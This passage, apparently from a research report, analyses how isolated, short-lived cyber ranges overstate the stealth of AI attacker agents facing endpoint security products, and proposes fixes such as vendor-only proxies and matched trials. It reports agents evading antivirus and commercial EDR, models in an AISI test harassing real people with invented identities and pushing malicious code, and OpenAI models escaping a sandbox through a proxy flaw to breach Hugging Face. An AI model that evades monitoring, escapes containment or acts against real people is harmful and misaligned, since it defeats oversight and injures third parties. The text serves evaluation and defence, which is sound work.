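On a third test platform, MHBench, a defending model with administrator access to every machine reduced the attacker's captures from 20 of 30 targets to none. It closed off the machines before the attacker could establish itself, so the result is not evidence about detection.

### Half an hour of history and six hours of observation

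The defending models' 30-minute head start is far shorter than the learning periods that vendors document. It also included cleanup, because both ranges began with malware and other traces of earlier intrusions. A baseline detector that started learning when the head start began would have learned partly from an infected network.

There was probably little office activity to learn from either. In one run on the military network, the attacker sent 21 phishing emails, which failed partly because no user interacted with them.

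Balassone and colleagues stopped each experiment after about six hours. They argue that longer sessions wouldn't have changed the outcomes, because by then the attackers had either taken over the network or run out of new things to try. This is convincing for the number of machines compromised, but less so for stealth. If they had stopped observing an hour after the attacker's first action, they would have missed three of the 13 detections and counted seven undetected runs instead of four. Continuing into the next day might have added detections, especially if a human analyst had read the logs in the morning.

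### Attackers that succeed after getting caught

*AgentCyberRange* puts more defensive pressure on the attacker. Some of its eight ranges have antivirus software, honeypots or a simulated defender that reacts to repeated failed logins and noisy scans. An attacker in these ranges has a reason to stay quiet, because it can lose access if a defense reacts.

AgentCyberRange scores an attacking agent by counting the markers it leaves on the machines it takes over, and the score doesn't include detection. The paper describes one kind of incident in which antivirus software removed a file that an agent had planted, and the agent altered the file and quickly regained access. The agent gets credit for the machine, although a stealth measure would record a detection. On a company network, the antivirus alert might have brought in an analyst before the agent's next attempt.

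The best agent, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 running in the company's Codex software, completed 31.7% of the tasks inside these networks. That figure includes both quiet and noisy successes. The study describes triggered honeypots and log warnings but does not report a rate for them.

A detector would have had many opportunities to catch the agents. Only 43 of the 156 machines are on the intended attack routes, and agents wasted many steps on machines with no exploitable weakness. A baseline detector might flag those visits on a long-lived network, but here the test software resets the range between runs and stops each task after two hours.

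### A verdict that ignores alerts

*BypassGym* (Yuan, Dong and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents against commercial endpoint products from Microsoft, Kaspersky, Elastic, Trend Micro, Sophos and Bitdefender. An agent had to build a program that would run on a protected Windows computer without the product stopping it. Agents succeeded in 71 of 90 runs.

The researchers deliberately left alerts out of the verdict. No product makes all its alerts available through a consistent public interface, so counting them would have made the six products hard to compare. Yuan and colleagues also argue that a real attacker may not care about an alert as long as the commands still work. That is reasonable for the first minute or two, but less so for an intrusion lasting hours, because an analyst who reads the alert can disconnect the computer.

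A program passed if it started, made an outside connection, kept running for about 80 seconds and then carried out a few remote commands. That is long enough for a cloud lookup but often too short for vendor analytics or for an analyst to open an alert.

Each test started from a clean snapshot, which keeps the tests comparable but also removes the consequences of failure. In 13 of the 71 successful runs, an earlier version of the program had already failed on the protected computer. Some of those failures may have been crashes, but if the product had blocked the program, a real security team would have had a warning before the successful attempt.

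BypassGym includes a useful control that the other studies lack. Before testing the agents, the researchers ran three well-known attack programs unmodified. All three worked on an unprotected computer, but 15 of the 18 combinations of program and product failed the checks, which shows that the products were active. An evaluator who reports that an AI agent went undetected needs similar evidence that the detector could detect attacks.

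The test equipment can also interfere with the results. In some tests, Bitdefender traced the suspicious activity to the researchers' own control script and deleted the script, and these tests counted as failures for the agent.

### Replaying the programs weeks later

Yuan and colleagues also looked for delayed detection by rerunning each of the 71 successful programs on the same product one to four weeks after the original runs. Before each rerun, they restored the computer from its snapshot and waited 24 hours so that the product could update itself. Sixty-two programs (87%) still passed. Five of the nine failures were on Kaspersky, three on Elastic and one on Microsoft Defender.

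The researchers' test shows only that most programs were not blocked, because a product could have raised an alert on all 62 without changing the result. Their statement that most "remained undetected" is therefore stronger than the test supports.

The cause of the nine failures is also uncertain. Five programs stopped running or disappeared, as one would expect if a product had learned to recognise them. The other four kept running but never connected back to the attacker's server. A product may have blocked the connection, or it may have failed for another reason. The share of programs that the products later learned to stop could therefore be 7% (5 of 71) or 13% (9 of 71), and even the five might include a crash. Running the same programs again on an unprotected computer would have helped to tell these cases apart, but the researchers describe no such control.

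The 24-hour wait also makes the later failures harder to interpret. Many of the original runs finished within 15 minutes, so the products had little time to update after each reset and may have been using content as old as the snapshot. With the latest update installed, some of the nine programs might have failed in the original test, so their later failure may reflect an outdated snapshot rather than something the vendor learned afterwards.

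Yuan and colleagues don't report whether cloud protection and sample uploads were on, so it's also unclear whether the vendors had seen the programs. If the products uploaded the files, the replay tested what vendors did with several weeks to analyse them. If not, it tested whether general updates happened to cover programs that no vendor had received. The researchers disclosed their results to all the vendors but don't say when. If they did so before the replay, the disclosure could have prompted some of the new detections.

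The replay imitates a later victim, like Bad Rabbit's later target in Ukraine, because the program reaches the restored computer after the vendor has had time to respond. On the first victim's computer, the program has been running for weeks by then, and the vendor may discover it from activity records and send an alert. BypassGym deletes the first computer's state, so it can't record such a late alert.

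The researchers also didn't repeat any test with the connection cut. The replay therefore can't separate the effect of updates from that of cloud services, and it doesn't measure how much detection an isolated range would lose.

### Which stealth claims the designs support

The table compares these studies with AISI's exercise in its own staging environment, where AISI did report what its monitoring flagged. "Not stated" means the set-up description does not settle the point.

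| Study | Detection products | Connection to vendors | History before the attack | Observation time | Did an alert count? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, The Last Ones | None | Not applicable | Not applicable | Up to 100 million tokens per attempt | No |
| Balassone and colleagues | Wazuh, Velociraptor and Elasticsearch, read by an AI defender | No internet | 30 minutes | About 5.5 hours | Yes, if the defender noticed |
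| Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, runs with timed detection | The same tools, read by an AI defender | Not stated | 30 minutes | About 4.5 to 12 hours | Yes, if the defender noticed |
| *AgentCyberRange* | Antivirus, honeypots or a simulated defender in some ranges | Not stated | None; reset between runs | Up to 2 hours | No |
| Yuan and colleagues | Six commercial products | Updates before the replay; cloud settings not stated | None; 24 hours in the replay | About 80 seconds | No |
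| AISI, staging environment | A basic alerting system and a more advanced monitor, both unnamed | As in production | Not stated | Two-week exercise | Yes |

The studies best support the claim that these AI attackers were noisy. Defending models detected them through scans and failed logins, and honeypots caught them in AgentCyberRange. This is fairly strong evidence because these defences were limited, and a company with a connected EDR product and months of history would normally have those signals and more. The main reservation is that unusual activity is easier to spot in a quiet range than in a busy office.

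Claims that an attacker went undetected are much weaker. Balassone and colleagues' four undetected runs are evidence only about two particular AI defenders using open-source tools for a few hours, so they don't support predictions about a company that uses Microsoft Defender or CrowdStrike. BypassGym provides evidence of whether a commercial product stops a program within about 80 seconds, and its replay adds some evidence about protection for later victims, but it can't show that a program raised no alert. The Last Ones doesn't support any claim about whether an attacker was stealthy.

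None of these studies combined an AI attacker instructed to hide, a connected commercial EDR product with weeks of history, and a count of every alert. The Horizon3.ai study had vendor analytics online, but its attacker was an automated penetration tester. The defenses in AISI's staging exercise came closest to this setup, but the exercise gives no stealth rate.

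## How the missing detection biases a stealth figure

None of these studies ran the same attack with and without the vendor's servers, so the size of the error in a stealth figure from an isolated range is unknown. Simple probability can still show which way the error should go and what its size depends on.

Let S(T) be the chance that an attack of n steps causes no detection before observation stops at time T. Measured stealth, counted by runs, is an estimate of this chance. If every layer of detection works independently of the others, and the outcome of one step doesn't affect the next, then

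S(T) = ∏ [1 − p(i, k, T)]

Here p(i, k, T) is the chance that layer i detects step k by time T, and ∏ multiplies over all layers and all n steps. The attack goes unnoticed only if every layer misses every step.

*Toward Responsible AI-Augmented Cyber Defense* (Aljumaily, Abed and Alseelawi, 2026) uses the same kind of product for whole attacks. With illustrative detection rates, one layer catches 61.6% of attacks, two catch 89.4% and three catch 95.2%. Isolating a range removes factors from the product. Because no factor is greater than 1, removing one can only raise the chance of going unnoticed or leave it unchanged.

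Some security specialists object to this kind of calculation because attackers act deliberately, not at random. Littlewood and Strigini (2004), in *Redundancy and Diversity in Security*, reply that the defender still doesn't know what the attacker will do or when the next attack will succeed. AI agents show this uncertainty clearly, since the same model can finish an attack in one run and fail in the next.

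### A worked example

This example uses invented numbers. An attack has 20 steps. At each step, local detection has a 3% chance of catching the attacker, the vendor's cloud services together have a 3% chance, and baseline detection has a 2% chance.

| Layers working | Calculation | Runs without a detection |
|---|---|---|
| Local only | 0.97²⁰ | 54% |
| Local and baseline | 0.97²⁰ × 0.98²⁰ | 36% |
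| Local and cloud | 0.97²⁰ × 0.97²⁰ | 30% |
| All three | 0.97²⁰ × 0.97²⁰ × 0.98²⁰ | 20% |

An evaluator using an isolated, short-lived range would report that the attacker went unnoticed in 54% of runs, although it would go unnoticed in only 20% of runs on a company's network. The same error looks minor when measured per step, because the attacker avoids detection on 97% of steps in the range and 92% on the company's network.

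The error is proportionally larger for longer attacks. The two run-level figures would be 86% and 67% for a five-step attack, and 38% and 7% for a 32-step attack, the length of The Last Ones.

The steps of a real attack are rarely independent. Suppose the agent picks an easily recognised tool in one run out of five, and local detection catches 15% of the steps in those runs and none in the others. The average is still 3% per step, but 81% of runs go unnoticed, instead of the 54% expected if steps were independent. Evaluators therefore have to count whole runs, because they can't work out a run-level figure from a per-step rate.

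### Overlap between layers

The layers aren't independent either. If the cloud catches only steps that local detection already catches, losing it makes no difference, and the company's figure is 36% instead of 20%. If baseline detection is redundant too, the figure is 54%, which matches the isolated range's. If no two layers ever catch the same step, together they catch 8% of steps, and 19% of runs go unnoticed. Even an evaluator who knew each layer's detection rate could say only that the company's figure lies between 19% and 54%.

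Littlewood and Strigini give an equation for two detectors, A and B:

P(both miss) = Q(A) × Q(B) + covariance

Q(A) and Q(B) are each detector's average chance of missing an attack. The covariance measures how much the two detectors tend to miss the same attacks. It is zero if their misses are unrelated and negative if each tends to catch what the other misses.

In the example, local detection and the cloud each miss 97% of steps, so the product of their miss rates is 0.9409. With complete overlap, they miss the same 97% of steps, which makes the covariance 0.0291. Over 20 steps, this small covariance raises the share of runs that both layers miss entirely from 30% to 54%. *Defense in Depth* (2019) expresses the same dependence as a multiplier on the product, here 1.03.

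A security product's design isn't enough to establish how much its layers overlap. Microsoft Defender consults the cloud mainly about unclear cases, which reduces overlap. But it may never query the cloud about a malicious file that looks harmless to its local engines, in which case both layers miss it.

An isolated run can't measure the overlap because it has no cloud results to compare with the local ones. Testing cloud detection separately would give its miss rate but not the covariance. As Littlewood and Strigini point out, someone has to test local and cloud detection together or find another way to estimate how their misses coincide.

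*A Survey on Security Metrics* (2016) describes a suitable measure called collective detection power, the share of attacks that at least one of a set of tools detects. AV-Comparatives comes close to measuring it with its offline and online scans, but only for files.

Littlewood and Strigini suggest sorting the attacks by type. If one of the detectors is about equally likely to catch every attack of a given type, the covariance within that type is zero and testing the detectors separately is enough. Evaluators would then need a detection rate for each type, but published tests often give only an average, which can also mislead comparisons between attackers who use different methods.

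### Changes in the ranking of models

An isolated, short-lived range favours two kinds of attacker, though not equally. Attackers that bring new files benefit from the missing cloud connection, because the vendor's classifiers and sandbox might have recognised those files. The missing baseline helps attackers that log on with stolen accounts and use programs already on the computer, since they leave few signs other than unusual activity.

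Suppose two hypothetical models each carry out 20 steps. Model A writes new tools. At each step, it has a 2% chance of being detected locally, 6% by the cloud and 1% by the baseline. Model B uses stolen accounts, and its corresponding chances are 3%, 1% and 3%. The table shows the share of runs in which each model goes undetected if the three layers are independent.

| Network | Model A (new tools) | Model B (stolen accounts) |
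|---|---|---|
| Isolated, short-lived range | 67% | 54% |
| Connected, short-lived lab | 19% | 44% |
| Isolated, long-lived range with an on-site baseline detector | 55% | 30% |
| Company network | 16% | 24% |

Model A is stealthier in the isolated, short-lived range, but Model B is stealthier in the company. Connecting the range to the vendor corrects the order but exaggerates the gap, which is 25 percentage points in the connected range and 8 in the company. An isolated range with a good history also gets the order wrong, and by a wider margin than the range with neither the connection nor the history.

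With ten runs per model, 67% and 54% are about one run apart, so chance alone could also easily reverse the models' order.

### Delayed detection as censored data

Suppose a run ends at hour four, but the vendor's analytics would have raised an alert at hour thirty. The evaluator records "no detection", although the run only shows that there was no detection in the first four hours. Statisticians call such an observation right-censored, meaning the event, if it happens at all, comes after observation stopped.

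Survival analysis is the branch of statistics for such data. Its best-known use is in medical studies, where some patients are still alive when the study ends. *Novelty Detection in Network Traffic* (2023) applies it to intrusion detection. Each observation has a time and a marker showing whether the event occurred or observation ended at that time.

The usual method is the Kaplan-Meier estimate. Each time a detection occurs, it calculates the share of runs still under observation that stay undetected, then multiplies these shares together. Suppose an evaluator makes ten runs. Three raise their first alerts at hours 1, 3 and 10, four end at hour 4 without an alert, and three end at hour 12 without one.

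| Hour of alert | Runs still under observation | Estimated share undetected |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 9/10 = 90% |
| 3 | 9 | 90% × 8/9 = 80% |
| 10 | 4 | 80% × 3/4 = 60% |

Measured stealth is therefore 80% at four hours and 60% at twelve. Counting the silent runs gives seven out of ten, or 70%, but this treats four hours of silence as equal to twelve.

An evaluator who averages the delay before detection over only the three detected runs gets 4.7 hours. The area under the Kaplan-Meier curve is 9.6 hours, which is the average time an attack stays undetected within the first twelve hours. *Accurate Evaluation of Quickest Changepoint Detectors via Non-parametric Survival Analysis* (Miyagawa and Ebihara, 2026) proves that cutting observation short makes both methods underestimate the true average delay, but that the resulting error is never larger for Kaplan-Meier than for the average over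 detected runs.

The method can't extend the curve past the longest run, so these ten runs contain no information about hour thirty. BypassGym's replay adds a much later check, but that check is on a restored computer, so it can't provide the rest of the curve for the first victim.

Kaplan-Meier also assumes that the reason a run ends is unrelated to how soon a detection would have come. Tests of AI agents can break this assumption because a run often stops when the agent reaches its goal. If fast agents are also noisy, the runs that end early are those most likely to have triggered an alert had they continued, so the estimate overstates stealth. Observing every run for the same length of time avoids this.

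Isolation causes a different problem, which survival analysis can't correct. In an isolated range, the vendor never receives the activity records, so its alert never arrives, however long the range runs. The survival curve flattens once the local layers have caught what they can. A reader who didn't know the range was isolated might take the flat part as evidence of a very stealthy attacker.

### Reasons the figure could be too low

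Removing a detection layer can't lower measured stealth, so if a range understates an attacker's stealth, the cause must be a change in the remaining layers or in the network around them.

Some local scanners may become stricter offline, but in the 20-step example, local detection would have to rise from 3% to 7.8% per step to make up for losing the other two layers. That is a large increase, and AV-Comparatives describes stricter offline scanning in only a few products and links it to on-demand scans, which perhaps nobody starts in a range without staff.

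Baseline detectors that alert on anything new could have a stronger effect. If the threshold on the rarity score is too low, every logon in a new network looks suspicious, so measured stealth could fall to zero whatever the attacker does. Runs without an attacker can show how much of this drop comes from false alerts. Suppose 60% of these runs raise an alert, and 20% of attack runs raise none. If false alerts are independent of the attack, 40% of attack runs would have no false alert. The attacker's own actions therefore go undetected in 20/40, or half, of runs.

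A range also has little ordinary activity for an attacker to hide in. Littlewood and Strigini recommend sorting test results by conditions such as network load as well as by type of attack. By that standard, a detection rate from a quiet range applies only to quiet networks. The difference between quiet and busy networks matters most when a person has to pick out the attacker's alerts from those that other users trigger.

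### How many alerts analysts face

In *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers*, Yang, Chen and colleagues studied the security operations centre of a US supercomputing centre with more than 17,000 active users. They collected 115.6 million alerts from its network monitoring tool between 2018 and 2022.

In the first part of the study, the tool raised about 134,000 alerts a day. The centre then introduced automatic blocking, and in the second part the tool averaged about 25,000 a day. Blocking dealt with 45% of those, which left about 13,800 a day for a team of nine. If all nine worked eight hours every day and split the alerts evenly, each would have to clear one every 19 seconds.

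In the second part of the study, only 1,114 of the 14.4 million alerts, or about 0.01%, came from successful attacks. Nearly half of the alerts had harmless explanations, such as a scheduled scan or an old system that the centre had decided to tolerate. Another 27% came from failed attacks, and the researchers couldn't determine the cause of the rest.

Even the 0.01% overstates how visible a typical attack was, because one of the three attacks produced 1,101 of the 1,114 alerts. Another produced 12. The third, in which somebody used an internal account to mine cryptocurrency, produced one alert on a day with 24,921 alerts. The centre caught the attack from that alert, thanks to a rule it had added after an earlier case. In a range without background activity, an analyst could hardly have missed that alert.

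Four of the 11 successful attacks during the study raised no relevant network alert, and all four used stolen accounts. Users noticed two, and other tools or people outside the team found the rest. A range without real users also lacks detection by users, which makes its stealth figures too high.

The study covers one research centre with an unusually open network, so its alert volumes may not match a typical company's, and it left out EDR alerts. It is still strong evidence that a working security team can face far more distraction than the defenders in a range.

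### From an alert to a response

An alert stops an intrusion only if a person or program acts on it. Yang and colleagues mention the break-in at the retailer Target, where security tools raised alerts but the security team didn't act on them in time.

In the attack with 1,101 alerts, almost three and a half hours passed between the first alert and the response. In November 2021, an intruder got into a database server through an account with no password, and the server began scanning other machines. The first alert came at 03:44, and an analyst recognised the attack and cut the server off at 07:11. A two-hour test of the same attack would have recorded a detection but no response.

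Staffing hours contribute to such delays. The centre operates around the clock but has more people on duty during the day. It discovered most attacks during working hours, with a peak between 8 and 10 a.m., although more attacks began outside working hours. Over a longer period going back to 2002, it noticed 66% of attacks on the day they started.

The same gap between detecting and stopping attacks appeared in the Horizon3.ai lab. Prinos and Brush combined NodeZero's attack records with Defender's. In the first and last attacks of each trial, most events in the combined records had a detection, but no more than 15.4% had a block or other preventive action. In one baseline attack, every event had a detection but none had a preventive action.

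The share of attacks a model counts as handled can depend heavily on what it assumes about unread alerts. In Aljumaily and colleagues' calculations, three layers detect 98.4% of attacks and analysts correctly recognise 90% of those they review. If the analysts have time for only a quarter of the alerts, the system still deals with 95.9% of attacks, because the model assumes that software acts on every unread alert. That assumption suits a product that contains intruders automatically. If the product is set only to raise alerts, unread ones have no effect, and the system deals with 22% of attacks.

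### Which bias should dominate

If any alert counts as a detection, analysts' workload does not affect the score. The missing detection layers should then be the main source of error and make measured stealth too high, unless the detectors also flag ordinary activity in a new network. The error should be largest for long attacks, short observation times and products that rely heavily on the cloud.

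The bias can reverse when a reader uses the same figure to predict whether a company would react. Suppose a company has all three layers from the 20-step example, so 7.8% of steps raise an alert, but its analysts recognise only a quarter of those steps as an attack. Nobody then reacts in 67% of attacks, so the isolated range's figure of 54% is too low. The range understates the attacker's stealth when analysts recognise less than about 39% of the steps that raise alerts, and overstates it when they recognise more.

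This reversal depends on human analysts, whose fatigue matters less if the company's security product automatically contains compromised accounts. An isolated range would probably lose that containment too, so the missing layers would again have the larger effect.

Neither bias matters much for a very noisy attacker. If local detection catches 30% of steps, fewer than one run in a thousand goes unnoticed, with or without the other layers. Such an attacker can also stand out on a busy network. In Yang and colleagues' study, the database server raised 1,100 alerts in about four hours, compared with an average of 0.14 per machine over the same length of time.

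Both biases are strongest for careful attackers, who trigger few local rules and whose few alerts are easy to overlook in an office. A test in which an AI defender reads every alert in an isolated range has both biases, because the vendor's detection is missing and the AI is more attentive than most human teams can be. The errors may partly cancel, but such a test can't show which is larger.

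## Ways to restore the missing detection, and their costs

The most direct fix is to open the range's network just enough for the security product to reach its vendor. Microsoft doesn't support its EDR product, Defender for Endpoint, on computers without a connection. Microsoft's *Configure your network environment to ensure connectivity with Defender for Endpoint service* allows a direct or proxied connection.

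### A proxy that admits only the vendor

A filtering proxy is a server that forwards requests to listed addresses and refuses all others. *Solving Network Connectivity for MDE and MDI* (Sykes, 2025) describes one that Microsoft's incident response team sets up for customers during break-ins. A script installs Squid, an open-source proxy, on a Linux server, along with a list of the addresses that Defender for Endpoint and Defender for Identity need. Administrators then enter the proxy in Defender's settings but not in the Windows network settings, so Windows itself still can't reach the internet. A server with four processor cores and 16 GB of memory has handled tens of thousands of computers, so the hardware costs little.

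If the list is complete, this restores cloud lookups, detonation, vendor analytics and automated containment. It doesn't give a new range the history that baseline detection needs.

The list is easy to get wrong. A reader of Sykes's article pointed out that signature updates don't use Defender's proxy setting, and a Microsoft employee agreed. Windows itself also downloads the list of revoked certificates, and Microsoft warns that cloud protection fails if Windows has no system-wide proxy for this. A range built using only the main steps in the article could therefore have working EDR but broken cloud lookups. Making Squid the system-wide proxy fixes both problems but also gives every program on the computer a route to the listed addresses. Builders who want a tighter range can put updates and certificate lists on an internal server.

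Microsoft stores uploaded samples under an Azure domain that it shares with its cloud customers, so an agent with its own Azure storage could send data out if the proxy allowed the whole domain. Builders should allow only the specific addresses that Defender uses. Computers running Windows 7 or Server 2008 R2 need the whole domain, which is a good reason to leave them out of the range. Microsoft also says that a proxy must not decrypt Defender's traffic, so the range's operators can see where data goes but not what it contains.

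A large military exercise shows that the arrangement is practical. Garside's *Elastic on Defence Cyber Marvel 2026* describes five days in February 2026 when up to 40 teams defended a range of more than 5,000 virtual systems. Each team had its own Squid proxy, and the computers sent their records to servers in Elastic's cloud, which received up to 800,000 events per second.

The exercise also shows why detection settings matter. The organisers set Elastic's EDR to alert without blocking. They also turned off its memory threat detection because it finds most of the attackers' implants (the programs that let them control a computer remotely). They allowed the full product only near the end, once the attackers had a strong foothold. An attacker may therefore have gone unnoticed on the first day because of these settings.

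### Checking the cloud path

Evaluators can test the connection with Microsoft's harmless test file. According to Microsoft's *Cloud-delivered protection demonstration*, the tester downloads a password-protected archive, extracts the file and tries to open it. Defender should report a virus and delete the file, and the Windows log should show event 1116.

SmartScreen, a Windows filter for unsafe downloads, may block the file first. The tester then has to override the block and open the file, because a SmartScreen warning doesn't show that Defender reached its own cloud service.

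The filtering proxy may also block the download, since the site hosting the file may not be on its list. The tester can copy the file in by hand, but should first confirm on an ordinary connected computer that a copied file still triggers Defender, because some of Defender's cloud checks apply only to internet downloads. Repeating the test with the proxy off also helps, because if Defender still deletes the file, a local signature caught it and the test doesn't show whether the cloud checks work.

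This check covers lookups, but it doesn't show that sample uploads work or that the EDR service receives activity records. To check the EDR service, the tester can run a well-known attack technique and wait for the alert to appear in the vendor's console. Prinos and Brush automated part of this work with software that ran seven checks before each experiment and did not start the experiment if a computer had lost its EDR enrolment. Evaluators should repeat the checks after the run, because an agent with administrator rights may have cut the connection during it. Cutting the connection would be a real success for the attacker, but it is a different result from never triggering an alert.

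### The conflict with containment

Evaluators have good reason to worry about any outside connection. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes tests in July 2026 in which seven models attempted two ranges over 122 runs. AISI had given the agents open internet access to download tools and had switched off the developers' misuse filters. In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations.

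Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, in 9 of its 43 runs. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs. Most of the actions were part of one sustained effort in which an agent proposed malicious code to a public software project and invented identities to pressure a maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm. AISI noticed because its general security monitoring flagged data the agent was sending through Tor, an anonymity network. It had no real-time monitoring of the evaluation itself.

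No agent broke out of its sandbox in these runs, because AISI had supplied the internet connection. The incident is therefore evidence about open internet access, but it provides little evidence about a proxy that allows only a short list of destinations. Such a proxy would have blocked the agents' connections to GitHub, Tor and the file-transfer service.

A short list also protects the results. In a test by Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, a Claude Opus 4.6 agent collected 19 of 27 flags on a practice network, but it had looked up published solutions. An agent that already knows the solution needs less scanning and guessing, so it would also seem stealthier than it is. In AISI's tests, one agent left public messages and accounts that later agents found and used, so separate runs weren't independent.

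The incident implies that the network has to enforce the limit, because an instruction to leave the vendor's servers alone would be weak protection. AISI later edited the summary Mythos 5 received of its earlier work to make clear that the target was a real person with no connection to the test. The model attacked as often as before, according to The Indian Express' *UK's AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people*.

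Limiting a range to a short list of permitted connections does not remove the risk that a model will break out. OpenAI (2026) describes a test environment whose only permitted connection was to an internal proxy for installing software packages. OpenAI's models found an unknown vulnerability in the proxy and moved through the company's research network to a machine with internet access. From there they broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data sets.

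A proxy for security traffic has the same weakness, since the agent can attack it and it has a connection outside the range. The agent may also reach the proxy in the course of its task, because the computers it tries to take over are allowed to use it. By default, Sykes's script accepts requests from any internal address, which in a range would include the attacker's own machine. Builders can at least restrict the proxy to the defended computers, keep it separate from other research systems and have someone watch its traffic during the run.

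AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations after the incident. On 1 October 2026 it reported that it had resumed most evaluation activity, with tighter internet controls, live monitoring and redesigned tests. When testing the most capable attackers, evaluators may reasonably decide not to permit even one vendor.

### Moving the vendor's work inside the range

A sealed range can still provide some of the vendor's functions locally, with a private reputation server or an on-site sandbox. The sandbox can be a commercial appliance or open-source software such as CAPE. Neither the reputation server nor the sandbox needs a live connection, but someone has to import updates.

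The reputation server restores lookups for known files and reduces false alarms about legitimate programs, but it can't identify a tool that an AI agent has just written. The sandbox can examine that tool if the endpoint sends it there and accepts the result. Otherwise the tool keeps running, and the sandbox only produces a report that someone may read later. Malware may also do nothing in a sandbox where it can't contact its controller, so the builders need to imitate enough of the internet for it to start.

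The range would still lack the vendor's analytics and largest classifiers. If the sandbox comes from another supplier, the evaluator is also testing a combination of products that perhaps no company uses.

There is little evidence on how much detection a private reputation server recovers. AV-Comparatives ran its offline scans without one. A server might well close much of the gap for the common malware in those tests, since vendors had had about a month to list the files. It would probably help very little with an agent's own tools.

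### Sending the evidence afterwards

Evaluators can also keep the range sealed during the attack and let the endpoint products contact their vendors afterward. They stop the agent, disconnect its machine and only then open the proxy. Defender and CrowdStrike's sensor then upload their stored activity records for the vendors' analytics to examine. Evaluators can also open the agent's files in a connected lab that runs the same product. They have to save copies of those files during the run, because agents may delete their tools.

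This largely avoids the containment problem, because no model is in control when the connection opens. Implants may still be running on the computers, so the proxy should keep its short list.

The method can restore detection but not blocking. Suppose the vendor's classifiers recognise a tool that the agent used at step 4 of a 20-step attack. The product might have stopped the tool within seconds in a company, but in the range the tool worked and the agent completed 16 more steps. The late result shows that step 4 would have raised an alert. It can't show what the agent would have done after a block. The agent might have given up, rewritten the tool or logged on with a stolen password.

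If a product only raises alerts, the evaluator can count the run as detected and use the record of the whole attack. If the product also blocks attacks, the record is reliable only up to the first step that the vendor would have stopped, because the later steps might never have happened.

Delays and missing context introduce further errors. If the evaluator waits a week, the vendor may have learned to recognise the tool, and the result mixes immediate and delayed detection. A copied file also arrives without the metadata of the original lookup. Some analytics may treat records that arrive 15 hours late differently from live ones. An evaluator can test for this by running a known attack twice, once with live uploads and once with late ones, and comparing the alerts.

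### A month of simulated work

A baseline detector still has no history unless the range runs for weeks before the attack with something resembling ordinary work. GHOSTS, an open-source program from Carnegie Mellon University, simulates a computer user. It browses websites, writes documents, sends email and runs commands on a schedule that the range's builders write.

A detector with a 30-day training period needs 30 days of history. Ten runs, each with its own 30-day history, would take 300 days one after another. Ten copies of the range could build up their histories in parallel and be ready in 30 days, but they would need ten times as many machines and licences.

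Snapshots take less work if the detector runs inside the range. The builders age the network once, save it and restore it for every run, which also restores the detector's history, though they may have to reset the clocks. This doesn't work for a detector on the vendor's servers, because the snapshot doesn't contain its history. If evaluators restore the range two months later, the servers have received no data in that time, and a profile of the past 30 days is empty. The range also has to stay connected to the vendor's servers for the full 30 days that the profile covers.

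Storage settings can also undo efforts to restore detection. In the military exercise that Garside describes, the system deleted records after ten days to save money. That was enough for a five-day exercise, but a rule that looks back 30 days would have had only a third of the history it needs.

A month of activity also makes it possible to tune the range's protections. Microsoft's guidance, as Prinos and Brush summarise it, is to run each new protection for 30 days in a mode that only records, add exceptions for legitimate software and then start blocking. A day-old range hasn't had time for this, so it has either untuned settings that no company would keep or settings that its builders guessed.

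The evidence for ageing a range is incomplete because Nyberg and colleagues' study of simulated users didn't include a detector that learns. Builders can check a range before the attack by having one simulated employee log on to a few servers she has never used. If no alert appears, either the detector hasn't learned enough or the simulated users' timetable is too random for unusual logons to stand out.

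### Repeating attacks after days or weeks

Evaluators can measure delayed detection by saving the files and commands from a successful attack and running them again after, say, a day, a week and a month. This is better than asking the model to attack again, since it would probably take another route.

Yuan and colleagues' replay left it unclear why some programs later failed. To make such a replay easier to interpret, evaluators should also run each program on an unprotected computer and count alerts as well as blocks. They could send the vendor only a random half of the tools. If the vendor's product later recognised both halves equally often, general updates would be the likely reason. If it recognised mainly the half the vendor had received, the likely reason would be that the vendor had those samples.

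A replay can't show whether the tool's first victim would get a late alert. To find out, evaluators have to leave the original computers running and connected after the attack. This occupies the range for weeks, but it also measures how long an intruder can stay, which companies care about.

### Matched trials

The remedies so far make a range more realistic, but they don't measure how wrong an isolated range's stealth figure was. To measure that, evaluators have to run the same attacks with and without the vendor connection and report the difference.

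This takes many runs if the agent attacks freely each time. If the true figures were 54% unnoticed without the connection and 30% with it, ten runs in each condition would measure the 24-point difference with a 95% confidence interval of roughly ±42 points, so the test could easily miss the effect. Narrowing the interval to ±10 points would take about 176 runs in each condition. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy cost $168, according to Help Net Security. At that price, the 352 runs would cost about $59,000. At 15.4 hours each, they would take 226 days on one copy of the range or 23 days on ten.

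Replaying recorded attacks is more efficient than running the agent separately in each condition. Suppose evaluators record 40 attacks and replay each one in both conditions, with blocking turned off so that every attack can finish. If 22 go undetected without the connection and 12 with it, the difference is 25 points. If the connected product also detects everything the isolated one does, the margin of error is about 13 points, compared with 21 for separate runs. Replays can't show how an agent adapts when a product blocks it, so evaluators still need some runs in which the agent acts freely.

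Evaluators can also vary the range's history, which makes four conditions. In the invented 20-step attack with independent layers, the connection lowers measured stealth by 24 percentage points in a new range (from 54% to 30%) but by only 16 in an aged one (from 36% to 20%). Evaluators therefore can't simply apply a correction measured in one kind of range to the other.

Prinos and Brush also recommend ablation studies, which remove or change one component at a time. They suggest varying the automation level and the list of accounts that the product is not allowed to contain. The vendor can change its service during such a study, so evaluators should alternate the conditions within each day instead of finishing one before starting the next.

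### What the vendor learns

Samples uploaded in a connected run can change how the product performs in the next one. If one model always goes first, the second model may face a vendor that has already analysed similar code. Clearing old alerts or opening a new vendor account doesn't undo this, because a vendor can use what it learns from one customer's files to protect all of them. Another institute that tests the same model a month later could get a lower stealth figure for the same reason.

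Prinos and Brush avoided this by turning off cloud protection and sample uploads, but they also lost the detection that depends on those features. Evaluators who keep both on can randomise the order of the models, and can run many copies of the range at once so that the vendor has less time to react. They can also hold back all manual submissions until the last run ends, but this conflicts with the advice to submit files promptly, so a short series of runs is better than a long one.

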